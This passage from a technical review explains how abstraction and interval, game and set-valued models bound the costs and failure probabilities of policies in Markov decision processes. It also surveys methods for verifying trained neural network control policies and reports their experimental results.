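$$\underline{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \bar{s}, a) = \min_{s \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s})} P_\phi(\bar{s}' \mid s, a), \qquad \overline{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \bar{s}, a) = \max_{s \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s})} P_\phi(\bar{s}' \mid s, a).$$

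In an example from Schmidt and colleagues, a block has two members. An action leads to a particular next block with probability 0.1 from one member and 0 from the other. In the averaged model, this probability is 0.05, which is wrong for both members. In the interval model, it is a range from 0 to 0.1.

To bound the cost of a block-constant policy, we work backwards and assume the least favourable costs and probabilities at each step:

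$$W(\bar{s}, t) = \sum_a \bar{\pi}(a \mid \bar{s}, t)\Big[\max_{s \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s})} C(s, a) + \max_{P} \sum_{\bar{s}'} P(\bar{s}')\,W(\bar{s}', t+1)\Big],$$

where $P$ ranges over all distributions within the intervals. Finding the worst one takes no search. Start by giving every next block its lowest probability, then raise the block with the highest cost-to-go to its upper limit, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a sound bound because each full state's own transition probabilities are among the options. Minimising instead of maximising gives a lower bound.

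The averaged probabilities also lie within the intervals. So if the average costs lie between the same minimum and maximum, the averaged model's estimate of a block-constant policy's cost lies between the two bounds, as does the true cost. The estimate's error is therefore at most the distance between the bounds.

The bounds can be loose because each interval is computed separately. Suppose an action leads from state $u$ to one hazard with probability 0.2 and to one safe block with probability 0.8. From $v$, it leads to a different hazard with probability 0.2 and a different safe block with probability 0.8. If we merge $u$ and $v$, each hazard has an interval from 0 to 0.2 and each safe block has one from 0 to 0.8. The interval model then allows both hazards to have probability 0.2 at once, so its worst-case probability of reaching a hazard is 0.4, although the actual probability is 0.2 from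 both $u$ and $v$.

### Games against an opponent

A stochastic game, in which two players choose in turn and chance decides the outcome, rules out such combinations. When the agent enters a block, an opponent chooses one of the block's members. The agent then chooses an action, and the next block depends on that member's transition probabilities. In the example with two hazards, the opponent can choose $u$ or $v$, but the probability of reaching a hazard is 0.2 either way. Members with identical transition probabilities for every action count as one option.

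The bound is sound because the opponent could always choose the state that the agent is in. It can still be too high, because the opponent may choose a different member on each visit, including members that the agent couldn't have reached from its previous state. For example, if the abstraction leaves out a bit that never changes in the full model, the opponent can change that bit at every step of the game.

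To check a given policy, we fix its action probabilities, so that only the opponent still has a choice. The game then becomes a version of the worst-state bound in which each state has its own costs and transition probabilities:

$$U(\bar{s}, t) = \max_{s \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s})} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s, t)\Big[C(s, a) + \sum_{\bar{s}'} P_\phi(\bar{s}' \mid s, a)\,U(\bar{s}', t+1)\Big].$$

This works for any policy, including one that distinguishes between merged states. For the policy that is in $u$ 90 per cent of the time, where its action costs 1, the bound is 1. This is slightly above the true cost of 0.9, but the check correctly rejects the policy for a budget of 0.6.

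### Bounds on the best policy and bounds on a given policy

Most published bounds from interval models and games apply to the optimal value. Schmidt and colleagues show that, for any partition, both constructions give a range that contains the optimal probability of reaching a set of target states. For the electric taxi, this could be the lowest achievable probability of running out of battery. If the range is 0.02 to 0.05, some policy runs out with probability at most 0.05, and no policy has a probability below 0.02. The upper bound doesn't apply to every policy, so one that a planner chose for its fares might still run out of battery on half its trips.

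The worst-case calculation also produces a policy. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of completing a task, and these hold both for the best possible policy and for the one computed from the worst case. Any other policy's probability of success can't exceed the upper bound, because no policy's can, but it can be far below the lower bound.

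A designer checking an existing policy therefore has to fix that policy before calculating the worst case, as in the formulas for $W$ and $U$. If the designer instead uses the best action at every step, the result applies to a different policy.

### Partitions based on causes

The width of these bounds depends on which states share a block. Schmidt and colleagues build partitions from what they call the causes of a property, such as running out of battery. They first solve the full model to find the optimal probability of the property in every state. They then use a threshold on this probability to select an "effect set", such as the states where the taxi is least likely to run out.

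Next, they describe states by yes-or-no conditions on the variables, such as "battery at least 3" or "signal is red". A cause is a combination of conditions that guarantees that a state is in the effect set, and that no longer does so if one drops any of the conditions. A collection of causes that covers the whole effect set then determines the blocks. Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways of forming them:

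- The one-shot partition puts two states in the same block if they satisfy the same causes. With $k$ causes there are at most $2^k$ blocks.
- The iterative partition divides the state space into slices and finds separate causes for each. In one version, each new slice contains the states that are likely enough to reach the previous slice.
- The causal-graph partition drops every variable that appears in none of the causes and keeps all values of the others.

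They prove that, for the same causes, the causal-graph partition always has at least as many blocks as the one-shot partition. They also split any block that mixes target states with other states.

In these partitions, states in the same block can have different transition probabilities. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary partition, the averaged model's optimal value can be above or below the true one, whereas intervals and games always give sound bounds. Cost-preserving abstractions are still exact. If all members of a block have the same costs and block probabilities, the average equals both the minimum and the maximum. Every interval then shrinks to a single number and the opponent's choice makes no difference, so all three models give the same exact values. Schmidt and colleagues take their averaging construction from Simão and colleagues, who use it only when the partition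 meets this condition.

### How well the causal partitions worked

The experiments used standard verification benchmarks, including grid worlds, network protocols and a resource scheduler. The smallest versions had between about 1,000 and 47,000 states. Schmidt and colleagues measured the share of states that remained, the width of the bounds, and the loss from following the abstract policy in the full model. The loss ranges from 0 for an optimal policy to 1 for the worst possible one. The table gives the results for games.

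| Partition | Size | Bounds and policies |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | under 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks | often reasonable |
| Iterative | usually larger than one-shot | narrow bounds on 10 of 14 benchmarks, good policies on 5 |
| Causal-graph | usually the largest; no reduction at all on 38% of the full set of benchmarks | worse than the other two |

Small models were much easier to get than accurate ones. For the one-shot partition with the threshold Schmidt and colleagues adopted, 84 of the settings they tried kept less than 30 per cent of the states. Only 37 had bounds narrower than 0.3, and 35 had a policy loss below 0.3. Even bounds 0.3 wide would be too loose for most safety checks, since they can't distinguish a failure probability of 0.01 from one of 0.31.

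On about half the benchmarks, the interval bounds had a width of 1, which rules nothing out. Using games instead improved the bounds in about two thirds of the experiments and often reduced the width to 0. Averaged models gave almost perfect policies in nearly half the experiments and reasonable ones in about 35 of 44. In the remaining cases the policies could be very bad, and there was no way to detect this from the averaged model.

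The abstractions worked best when whole variables, or large parts of their ranges, were irrelevant to the property. They worked badly on artificial models whose outcome depended on a single state. In those cases, the method sometimes found only one cause and produced a model with two states.

The main limitation, which Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method has to analyse the whole model before it can build a smaller one, so the abstraction saves no computation for a single check. Finding the causes also takes a lot of computation, and some calculations for medium-sized models hadn't finished after 12 hours.

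Reusing causes might avoid this work. Schmidt and colleagues found causes in small versions of a problem and applied them to larger ones, reducing the larger models to less than 20 per cent of their original size. The resulting policies were close to optimal on several models but sometimes the worst possible on others. Intervals and games still give sound bounds after such a transfer, so a poor partition would produce a wide range.

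All these results concern the probability of reaching certain states. Schmidt and colleagues expect extending the method to accumulated rewards would need only minor changes to the definitions and proofs, but the verification tools they used couldn't check reward properties on this kind of interval model.

### Tighter models for continuous systems

A continuous state, such as a vehicle's position, can take infinitely many values, so a block's members can't be checked one by one. A common method divides the state space into regions and the possible values of the random disturbance into cells of known probability. For each region, action and cell, it calculates the reachable set, which contains every point where the system could be one step later.

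In an interval model, the lower limit on the probability of reaching a given next region is the total probability of the disturbance cells whose reachable set lies entirely inside that region. The upper limit is the total probability of the cells whose reachable set overlaps the region. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) shows how much information this loses, using an example with six regions in a row and five equally likely disturbance cells. The first cell's reachable set overlaps regions 1 and 2, the second's overlaps regions 2 and 3, and so on up to regions 5 and 6. None of these sets fits inside a single region, so every lower limit is 0. The model therefore allows the system never to land in region 5 or 6, although the fifth cell always takes it to one of them.

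They suggest a set-valued model instead. Each cell has an exact probability and leads to a group of regions, and only which region in the group is reached is uncertain. If regions 5 and 6 were the goal, the set-valued model would give a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 of reaching it in one step, compared with 0 to 0.6 for the interval model.

The worst case is also easy to calculate. Suppose $v(s')$ is the worst-case probability of completing the task from region $s'$. If cell $c$ has probability $P(c)$ and leads to the group $q_c$, the worst-case probability for an action is

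$$\sum_c P(c) \min_{s' \in q_c} v(s').$$

Gracia and Lahijanian also consider interval models with additional intervals for groups of regions. They prove that, for the same regions and cells, every distribution the set-valued model allows is also allowed by these models, whichever groups the designer adds. The extra intervals also make the worst case harder to calculate, because the calculation requires a linear program. Set-valued models avoid the linear program but need more memory than ordinary interval models because they store every group.

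### When finer partitions don't help

The 2026 paper proves that smaller regions do not always give tighter bounds in interval models built from reachable sets. Suppose the dynamics double the distance between nearby states. In a uniform partition, the image of a region is then larger than any single region, so it always overlaps at least two, however small the regions are. Every lower limit is 0, and the upper limits count each disturbance cell at least twice. If exactly half of the disturbances lead into the goal, the upper limits for the goal regions add up to at least $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5, but the bounds are 0 and 1 at every resolution.

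Gracia and Lahijanian also give a condition under which refinement does work. For each region and action, they consider the largest Wasserstein distance between any two distributions the model allows. If the maximum of these distances shrinks to zero as the regions get smaller, the lower and upper bounds both approach the true optimum, and so does the computed controller's success probability. An algorithm that keeps refining the partition until the bounds are close enough then always finishes. The result covers tasks with a finite time limit in systems whose dynamics are known and reasonably smooth.

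Set-valued models meet this condition. If $\eta$ is half the diameter of the largest region, and the dynamics magnify distances by at most a factor of $L$, the Wasserstein distance is at most $(4L + 2)\,\eta$. The total variation distance between two allowed distributions can stay at 1, because one can put all its probability in regions where the other has none. But these regions are close together, and nearby states have similar chances of success when the dynamics are smooth. A margin based on total variation would therefore not reflect the improvement at all.

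The negative result applies to one way of building interval models. For some simpler systems, such as those with additive Gaussian disturbances, earlier methods compute the tightest interval for each transition, and those bounds do converge. Gracia and Lahijanian also leave open whether their condition is necessary.

Both kinds of model were tested on a temperature controller that had to bring the temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 within 20 steps without leaving the range from 19 to 22. After eight rounds of refinement, with 1,280 regions and 256 disturbance cells, the gap between the set-valued model's bounds was below 2 per cent. The gap for the interval model didn't narrow.

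In the second test, a cart had to reach a charging station within 60 steps while avoiding obstacles. If it drove through water, it also had to dry off on a carpet before charging. For a large part of the map, the interval model's lower and upper bounds on the probability of success were practically 0 and 1, even with the finer partition. The set-valued bounds were tighter and improved as the regions became smaller.

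## Checking trained neural policies

To bound a policy's cost in an inexact model, the designer needs the policy's action probabilities in every state of a block. If the policy is a table, the designer can look them up. Policies from deep reinforcement learning are neural networks, often with continuous inputs, so a block can contain infinitely many states, and the network may give different probabilities in each. The abstraction therefore has to cover the network as well as the environment.

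The networks in this section take the state as a list of numbers. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant to each sum and replaces negative results with zero. (A unit that does this is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.) The output layer has a score $z_a(s)$ for each action $a$. The agent either takes the action with the highest score or chooses at random with the softmax probabilities

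$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}}.$$

Even one decision is hard to analyse over a whole region of states. Each ReLU is either active or zero, so a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has up to $2^{128}$ combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls checks of single decisions "step-wise". Such a check can prove that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. But small errors can add up over an episode, so a policy can pass a check at every step and still reach an unsafe state. The three methods below analyse whole episodes.

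### Bounding action probabilities over a region

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, check neural networks that choose actions probabilistically. They assume the environment is known and deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. They compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching a failure state within $k$ steps, and the bound holds for every state in a given starting set.

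Their abstract states are regions with flat sides, such as rectangles or octagons. For each region and action, the program computes another region that contains every state the action could lead to. It also needs limits on the probability of each action. It gets these by finding the lowest score $l_a$ and the highest score $u_a$ of each action anywhere in the region, using a linear program with an extra 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU. An action's softmax probability rises with its own score and falls with the others, so

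$$\frac{e^{l_a}}{e^{l_a} + \sum_{b \neq a} e^{u_b}} \;\leq\; \pi(a \mid s) \;\leq\; \frac{e^{u_a}}{e^{u_a} + \sum_{b \neq a} e^{l_b}}.$$

Suppose the score for braking lies between 1 and 2 in some region, and the score for accelerating lies between 0 and 1. The probability of braking is then between 0.5 and about 0.88. These limits are sound but can be loose, because the highest score for one action and the lowest for the other may occur in different states. If the score for braking is always 1 higher than the score for accelerating, the true probability is about 0.73 throughout the region.

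The method splits a region if the upper and lower limits on some action's probability are further apart than a chosen threshold. To check this, it first evaluates the network at 1,000 random states in the region. If the sampled probabilities for an action already differ by more than the threshold, it splits the region immediately. Otherwise, it solves the exact program to decide. It uses the sampled probabilities to choose a cut that separates states where the action is likely from states where it is unlikely.

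The pieces and their limits form an interval model. In a region $\bar{s}$, an opponent picks a piece $j$ and then any transition probabilities within that piece's intervals. If two actions lead to the same next region, their limits add up. With $n$ steps left, the bound on the failure probability is

$$F(\bar{s}, n) = \max_j \max_P \sum_{\bar{s}'} P(\bar{s}')\, F(\bar{s}', n-1),$$

where $F$ is 1 for any region that contains a failure state, and $F(\bar{s}, 0) = 0$ for all others.

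The effect of small errors in the limits grows with the number of steps. Suppose a car stays in one region and takes a dangerous action with probability 0.01 at each step, but the upper limit for the region is 0.05 because of other states in it. Over seven steps, the true failure probability is about 0.07 and the bound is about 0.30. A high bound therefore doesn't show that a policy is unsafe. Minimising over the intervals can't show this either because, as Bacci and Parker note, the result isn't necessarily a lower bound on the failure probability.

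### Results on a ball, a car and a pendulum

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three control problems. In the first, a paddle must keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car must not run into the car ahead, starting anywhere from 3 to 10 metres behind it at 26 to 32 metres per second. In the third, a pendulum must stay close enough to upright to recover. The networks had two hidden layers, with 32 units each for the first problem and 64 each for the other two. Runs could take up to three hours on a desktop computer, and most of the numbers of steps are the largest that fitted within that limit.

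To save time, the program can merge a new region into an earlier one that fully contains it. This makes the model smaller but can loosen the bound. The table shows selected results, and those for the ball use the larger of two starting sets.

| Problem | Region shape | Merging | Abstract states | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 steps | rectangles | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
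| Ball, 20 steps | octagons | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Ball, 20 steps | rectangles | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Car, 7 steps | octagons | yes | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 |
| Car, 7 steps | octagons | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Car, 7 steps | shapes fitted to the policy | yes | 9,234 | 0.47 | 70 |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | rectangles | no | 16,695 | 0.057 | 69 |

With octagons, the program proves that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps. The bound of 0.63 for the same policy therefore comes entirely from using rectangles, some of which grew so large that they overlapped the failure states. The car's policy may also be perfectly safe, but the best bound after two and a half hours still allows a crash in 3 per cent of episodes. For the pendulum, the program finished only with rectangles and a loose splitting threshold of 0.5, and ran out of time with tighter thresholds or other shapes. In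 all three problems, it spent most of its time building the model rather than solving it.

### Keeping only the transitions the policy takes

Policy predicate abstraction instead checks whether the policy can reach an unsafe state. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced it for problems whose state is a list of whole numbers, each within a fixed range. The policy always takes the action with the highest score. An action may have several possible outcomes, and the method ignores how likely each one is.

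A predicate is a linear condition on the state, such as "$x \geq y$". States that satisfy exactly the same predicates form a block. The abstract model has a transition from one block to another if at least one state in the first block has both of these properties:

- the network chooses some action there, and
- one possible outcome of that action is in the second block.

Every path the policy can take in the full model has a counterpart in the abstract model. So if no abstract path leads from a starting block to a block with an unsafe state, the policy is safe from every starting state, for any number of steps.

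To decide whether a transition exists, the program passes the conditions to a constraint solver, which either finds a state that satisfies them all or proves that there is none. An example from the paper has two variables $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 5, and the single predicate $x \geq y$. An action that lowers $x$ by 1 is available whenever $x \geq y$. It makes the predicate false only in the five states from $x = y = 1$ to $x = y = 5$. Any one of these is enough for a transition in an ordinary abstraction, but a policy predicate abstraction also requires that the network chooses the action in at least one of them. The solver's conditions therefore include the equations for every unit of the network.

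These equations make the queries slow to solve. Vinzent and colleagues found that a general-purpose solver rarely finished. They had much more success with Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks, which treats the variables as real numbers. If Marabou finds no real solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If it finds one with $x = 2.5$, the program runs Marabou again, separately with $x \leq 2$ and with $x \geq 3$, and continues this way until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

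Restricting the abstraction to one policy can also save work, since a fixed policy usually reaches far fewer states than all possible policies together. On some problems this saved more time than analysing the network took, so the abstraction was faster to build than an ordinary one that ignored the policy.

### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

An abstract path to an unsafe block doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, because the path's transitions may come from different states of the same block. Such a path is called a spurious counterexample. In the original method, the user chose the predicates, and a poor choice could leave the policy's safety undecided. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the choice with counterexample-guided refinement, a standard technique in program verification. The refinement starts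 without predicates and uses each spurious path to find new ones.

For a small example, take a taxi whose charge is 1 or 0 and whose position is a whole number from 0 to 5. Driving moves it one position forward and uses up the charge, and parking changes nothing. The taxi starts at position 0 with a charge of 1, and a charge of 0 is unsafe. With a charge of 1, the network parks at positions 0 and 1 and drives from positions 2, 3 and 4. The policy is safe, since the taxi parks at position 0 forever. Refinement could prove this as follows:

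1. Without predicates, all states are in one block, which contains both the starting state and unsafe states. The starting state itself is not unsafe, so this counterexample is spurious. The program adds the predicate "charge is 0".
2. There are now two blocks. An abstract path leads from the charged block to the empty one by driving, because the network drives from position 4, for example. From the real starting state, driving would also empty the battery, but the network parks there. The path is therefore spurious because of the network's decision. The program adds a predicate that separates the two states, "position is less than 4".
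3. The block with a charge of 1 and a position below 4 still contains positions 2 and 3, where the network drives. If the solver finds position 2, the program adds "position is less than 2".
4. The starting block now contains only positions 0 and 1. The network parks in both, so no transition leads out of the block, and the policy is safe.

In ordinary program verification, a path is spurious only because of how the system moves, as in the first step. Here, a path can also be spurious because the network disagrees with it, and the second and third steps handle this case. Vinzent and colleagues call this way of separating states "witness splitting". Their alternative separates the state where the network disagrees with the path from every other state. In the example, the alternative would isolate position 0 and finish one round earlier, but in large problems it can produce a great many small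 blocks.

For each abstract path, the program tests only one matching path in the full model, since testing all of them at once would require a copy of the network for every step. It may therefore wrongly treat an abstract path as spurious, but that path remains in the refined abstraction if another starting state can follow it. Every refinement separates at least two states that shared a block, and there are finitely many states, so the program eventually proves safety or finds a real unsafe path.

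### Which policies the method could decide

The test problems included stacking blocks without putting too many on the table, sliding tiles while avoiding certain positions (the 8-puzzle), and driving a loaded truck over a weak bridge. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. Some also considered the cost of each move, which adds variables to the state. Each run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The table shows results with witness splitting.

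| Problem | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 9 seconds | safe, 13 seconds | safe, 82 seconds |
| 4 blocks, with costs | safe, 6 minutes | safe, 10 minutes | safe, 7 hours |
| 6 blocks, with costs | safe, 40 minutes | safe, 22 minutes | undecided |
| 8 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 8 hours | undecided | undecided |
| 8-puzzle, costs ignored | unsafe, 5 minutes | safe, 11 hours | safe, 12 hours |
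| Truck | unsafe, 1 second | unsafe, 1 minute | unsafe, 1 second |

Of the 27 policies in the experiments, the program proved 14 safe, found unsafe paths for 6 and left 7 undecided. It reached a verdict on every policy with 16 units per layer. The slowest proof finished 15 minutes before the time limit, and progress usually stalled at around 80 predicates.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. None of its algorithms proved any policy safe, but for three of the six unsafe policies, at least one algorithm found the unsafe path faster. Simpler approaches had done no better in the 2022 experiments. Listing every state the policy can reach took under a second on a small racing problem but ran out of memory on all the others. On those other problems, searching for progressively longer unsafe paths never got beyond seven steps.

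In the blocks and tiles problems, a move sometimes fails. The method counts a policy as unsafe if any sequence of successes and failures leads to an unsafe state, even if that sequence has a probability of one in a billion. If a policy chooses an action that isn't available, the episode stops. A policy that gets stuck immediately therefore counts as safe, so a proof of safety doesn't show that the policy completes its task.

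### Learning a discrete model and a simpler policy

Both earlier methods need an exact description of the environment. The method in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) needs only the ability to run policies in the environment. It starts with a trained policy and records what happens when the agent follows it. It then trains a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each input into a short code and a decoder network reconstructs the input from the code. Each code is a string of bits that represents an abstract state. Some of the bits record labels such as "failed", so no abstract state groups failed states with others.

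The same training produces transition probabilities and rewards for the abstract states, along with a distilled policy, a simpler policy trained to imitate the original but taking only the code as input. The abstract model and the distilled policy together are small enough for an ordinary model checker, which can compute, for instance, the distilled policy's probability of failure in the abstract model.

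To relate this result to the real environment, Delgrange and colleagues use the average transition error

$$L_P = \mathbb{E}_{s, a}\Big[d_{TV}\big(P_\phi(\cdot \mid s, a),\, \bar{P}(\cdot \mid \phi(s), a)\big)\Big],$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance and the average is over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment. The error margin for block-constant policies used the largest such distance, $\varepsilon_P$, which one can't measure without examining every state. An average can be estimated from a sample.

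Their bound concerns the discounted probability of failure, in which a failure after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure after 100 steps counts as about 0.37. Each later step contributes at most $L_P$ times its discount, so the average difference between the two models is at most

$$\gamma L_P + \gamma^2 L_P + \dots = \frac{\gamma L_P}{1 - \gamma}.$$

A similar bound for discounted rewards also includes the average error in the rewards, and it would apply equally to a cost.

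To estimate $L_P$, the program runs the distilled policy and averages $1 - \bar{P}(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t), a_t)$, the probability the abstract model assigned to anything other than what happened. About 33,400 steps are enough to determine this average to within 0.01 with 99.5 per cent confidence. But the average overestimates $L_P$ when the abstract model spreads probability over several next states. If two next blocks each have a probability of 1/2 and the model assigns them those probabilities, $L_P$ is 0 but the estimate is 0.5.

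The experiments covered five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The encoder represented each abstract state in 9 to 16 bits, depending on the task, which allows 512 to 65,536 abstract states. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals. The first attempts at training failed because the encoder gave almost all states the same code. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by adjusting the training objective and replaying rare states more often.

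The estimated transition errors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, which is too high for a useful failure bound. With an error of 0.2 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the difference is 19.8, although two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. At that error, the bound is below 1 only if $\gamma$ is less than 5/6, which gives a failure ten steps away a weight of at most 0.16. A bound of 0.1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ would require an error of about 0.001. It would also require a much larger sample, since an uncertainty of 0.01 in the estimate adds 0.99 to the bound. The true error may be well below the estimate, but then the experiments don't show how good the models are.

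The guarantee applies only to the distilled policy. Suppose the original network brakes at 3.0 metres from an obstacle and accelerates at 3.2 metres, and the encoder gives both states the same code. The distilled policy has to use the same abstract action probabilities in both. It may therefore have a different probability of crashing from the original, even if it earns the same average reward. To rely on the guarantee, a designer has to deploy the distilled policy in place of the original network.

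### What each method guarantees

| | Bacci and Parker | Policy predicate abstraction | Delgrange and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | failure probability within $k$ steps is below a bound | no failure, ever | with high confidence, the abstract values are close to the real ones on average |
| Policy covered | the trained network, choosing at random | the trained network, taking the highest-scoring action | the distilled policy |
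| Starting states | every state in the starting set | every state that meets the starting condition | an average over the states the policy visits |
| Environment | known and deterministic | known, with whole-number variables | unknown, but available for sampling |

The differences matter most for rare states. If the distilled policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time in some state, the error there can be up to 1,000 times the average error. So an abstract model could be accurate overall but badly wrong about the one situation in which the agent crashes. The other two methods account for the worst starting state, which an expected-cost budget does not.

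Policy predicate abstraction can't represent randomised policies, such as the best policy in the six-state example. Bacci and Parker's method can, but it bounds the probability of failure. Bounding any other expected cost would require extending the method with costs for each region.

### Later work, up to 2026

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) is the most direct successor to policy predicate abstraction and extends the method to probabilistic safety. In a 2022 summary of his doctoral research, Vinzent had planned to keep the same blocks and transitions and then use a program to compute failure probabilities in the abstract model. The extended method can distinguish a policy that fails once in a billion episodes from one that fails in half of them. It also changes what counts as a counterexample. If the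 limit on the probability of failure is 0.01, many low-probability paths can together exceed it even if no single path does.

Other work concerns the choice of predicates. Witness splitting uses only conditions on single variables, such as "position is less than 2", but the boundary between a network's decisions usually depends on several variables. A boundary along $x + y = 5$, for example, needs a staircase of such conditions. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, by Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, looks for predicates that suit the particular network.

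Tools for analysing single decisions have developed faster than methods for whole episodes. The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares several tools that find the states in which a network chooses an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method took 0.3 seconds and found about 90 per cent of the unsafe region. The sampling result is useful for deciding where to retrain a network, but a proof of safety must also cover the other 10 per cent. Faster sound tools would speed up both interval models and policy predicate abstractions, which spend much of their time analysing single decisions.

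For whole episodes, Marzari and colleagues report that there are still no standard benchmarks and that the growth of the state space is the main obstacle. Without such benchmarks, the results above can't be ranked against each other, because a car over 7 steps and 8 stacked blocks are different problems with different guarantees. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) is more pessimistic about robots, and describes it as unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully.

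Recurrent networks are even harder to check because they carry an internal state from one step to the next. Their actions depend on the whole history, so an abstract model has to group these internal states too. Many of these states can never arise, and if the abstraction doesn't exclude them, the check may reject a safe policy because of a state the network could never reach.
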